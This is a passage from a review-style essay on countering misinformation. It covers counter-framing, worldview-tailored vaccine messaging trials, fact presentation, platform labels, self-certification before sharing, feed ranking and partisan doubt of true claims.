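None of these defences is designed for an emphasis frame made up entirely of true statements. The Hillside message's claim that one in twenty tests failed is true, so the remedy is to supply what the sender left out. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, equally strong opposing frames roughly cancelled out when people heard them together, which suggests how a counter-frame could work. But those experiments dealt with ordinary political argument, not deliberate deception.

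Trials against misinformation have mostly tested a different kind of framing. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation* (Dickinson, Makowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 35 studies, several of which adapted an accurate message to the audience's worldview. In the largest of these, with 15,014 people, written information about vaccines worked on the most hesitant. Another, with 2,916 people, increased trust and acceptance of vaccination. A third, with 187 people, found no effect. Dickinson and colleagues rate the approach as effective but warn that it may backfire with some groups.

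Giving people facts about a policy may also help as a defence, since facts weakened the influence of party cues in Tappin and McKay's experiments. How the facts are presented also matters. In the German experiment on prayer rooms, adding percentages to a table reduced ideological bias far more than teaching people to calculate them. Newspapers and health services could easily make this change, and readers would benefit without having to be vigilant.

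### Changes to platforms

Most defences depend on the reader noticing a prompt, playing a game or remembering a correction. Platforms could instead change what people see or how easily they can share it. Van der Linden and colleagues think such changes might be more effective than any defence aimed at individuals, but they concentrate on individual defences, which raise fewer concerns about free expression and depend less on the platforms' goodwill.

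Labels and corrections are the platform measures that researchers have studied most, according to *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023). But a label can only reduce the effect of a story that someone has flagged. In the Facebook study of vaccine stories, flagged stories accounted for only about 2% of the estimated harm, so even labels that erased their whole effect would have left nearly all of it. In April 2025 Meta stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States and began testing notes written by users, so flagging there now depends on volunteers.

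Another approach is to make sharing slightly harder. In *Self-certification*, participants in a simulated social network had to say whether each post was true, and could share only the posts they had called true. Someone who shares a false story for fun, or to hurt the other side, can ignore an accuracy prompt, but under this rule has to lie to share the story. Dishonest users will do so, and the rule does not stop people who sincerely believe the story. Sincere believers may be the larger problem on subjects where trusted leaders have spread the falsehood.

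Facebook and Instagram users saw more untrustworthy content when researchers replaced the companies' ranking with a chronological feed, which ordered posts by time regardless of reliability. A feed that favoured reliable sources might do better, but outside researchers can seldom test one because they need a company's cooperation.

### Identity, the neglected bias

van der Linden and colleagues end the American Psychological Association's 2025 statement with eight recommendations. They advise health workers and officials not to repeat a false claim except to correct it, to correct it often, and to do so through people whom the audience trusts, including religious, political and community leaders. They want prebunking to be the first line of defence, starting at an early age and with regular boosters. Because a corrected belief may not change what anyone does, they recommend combining corrections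 with methods that already promote healthy behaviour, such as counselling and incentives. The remaining recommendations ask for cooperation with platforms, access to their data, and money for research that compares defences.

Trusted messengers are the only item on that list that deals with group loyalty. Yet the same statement cites an analysis in which partisan reasoning was the best single explanation of why people share misinformation. Dickinson and colleagues also ask for work that addresses political polarisation more directly.

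The usual way of scoring a defence may miss the main error that partisan bias causes. According to the Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, which describes research by Gawronski and two colleagues, partisan bias misleads people mostly by making them doubt true claims, not by making them believe false ones. A defence that lowers belief in falsehoods would not correct that error, and one that spreads doubt would make it worse. Paying people to be accurate reduced the error by making them more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. Combining an accuracy prompt with the inoculation video may also have reduced it, because the combination raised belief in true headlines, but the abstract of that research does not specify whose politics the headlines favoured.

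Giving users feedback on their judgements would be cheaper for platforms than paying them a dollar for each correct one, which no platform is going to do. In *Facts Over Partisanship*, partisans came to rely on trustworthy sources from either party once they could see which sources had been right. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that telling people how well they judged headlines also counteracts excessive scepticism. A news app could show its readers each month which of the stories they had believed turned out to be false. Some would probably accept the corrections and still trust the outlet that had misled them, as people tended to do in the experiments on polarised sources.
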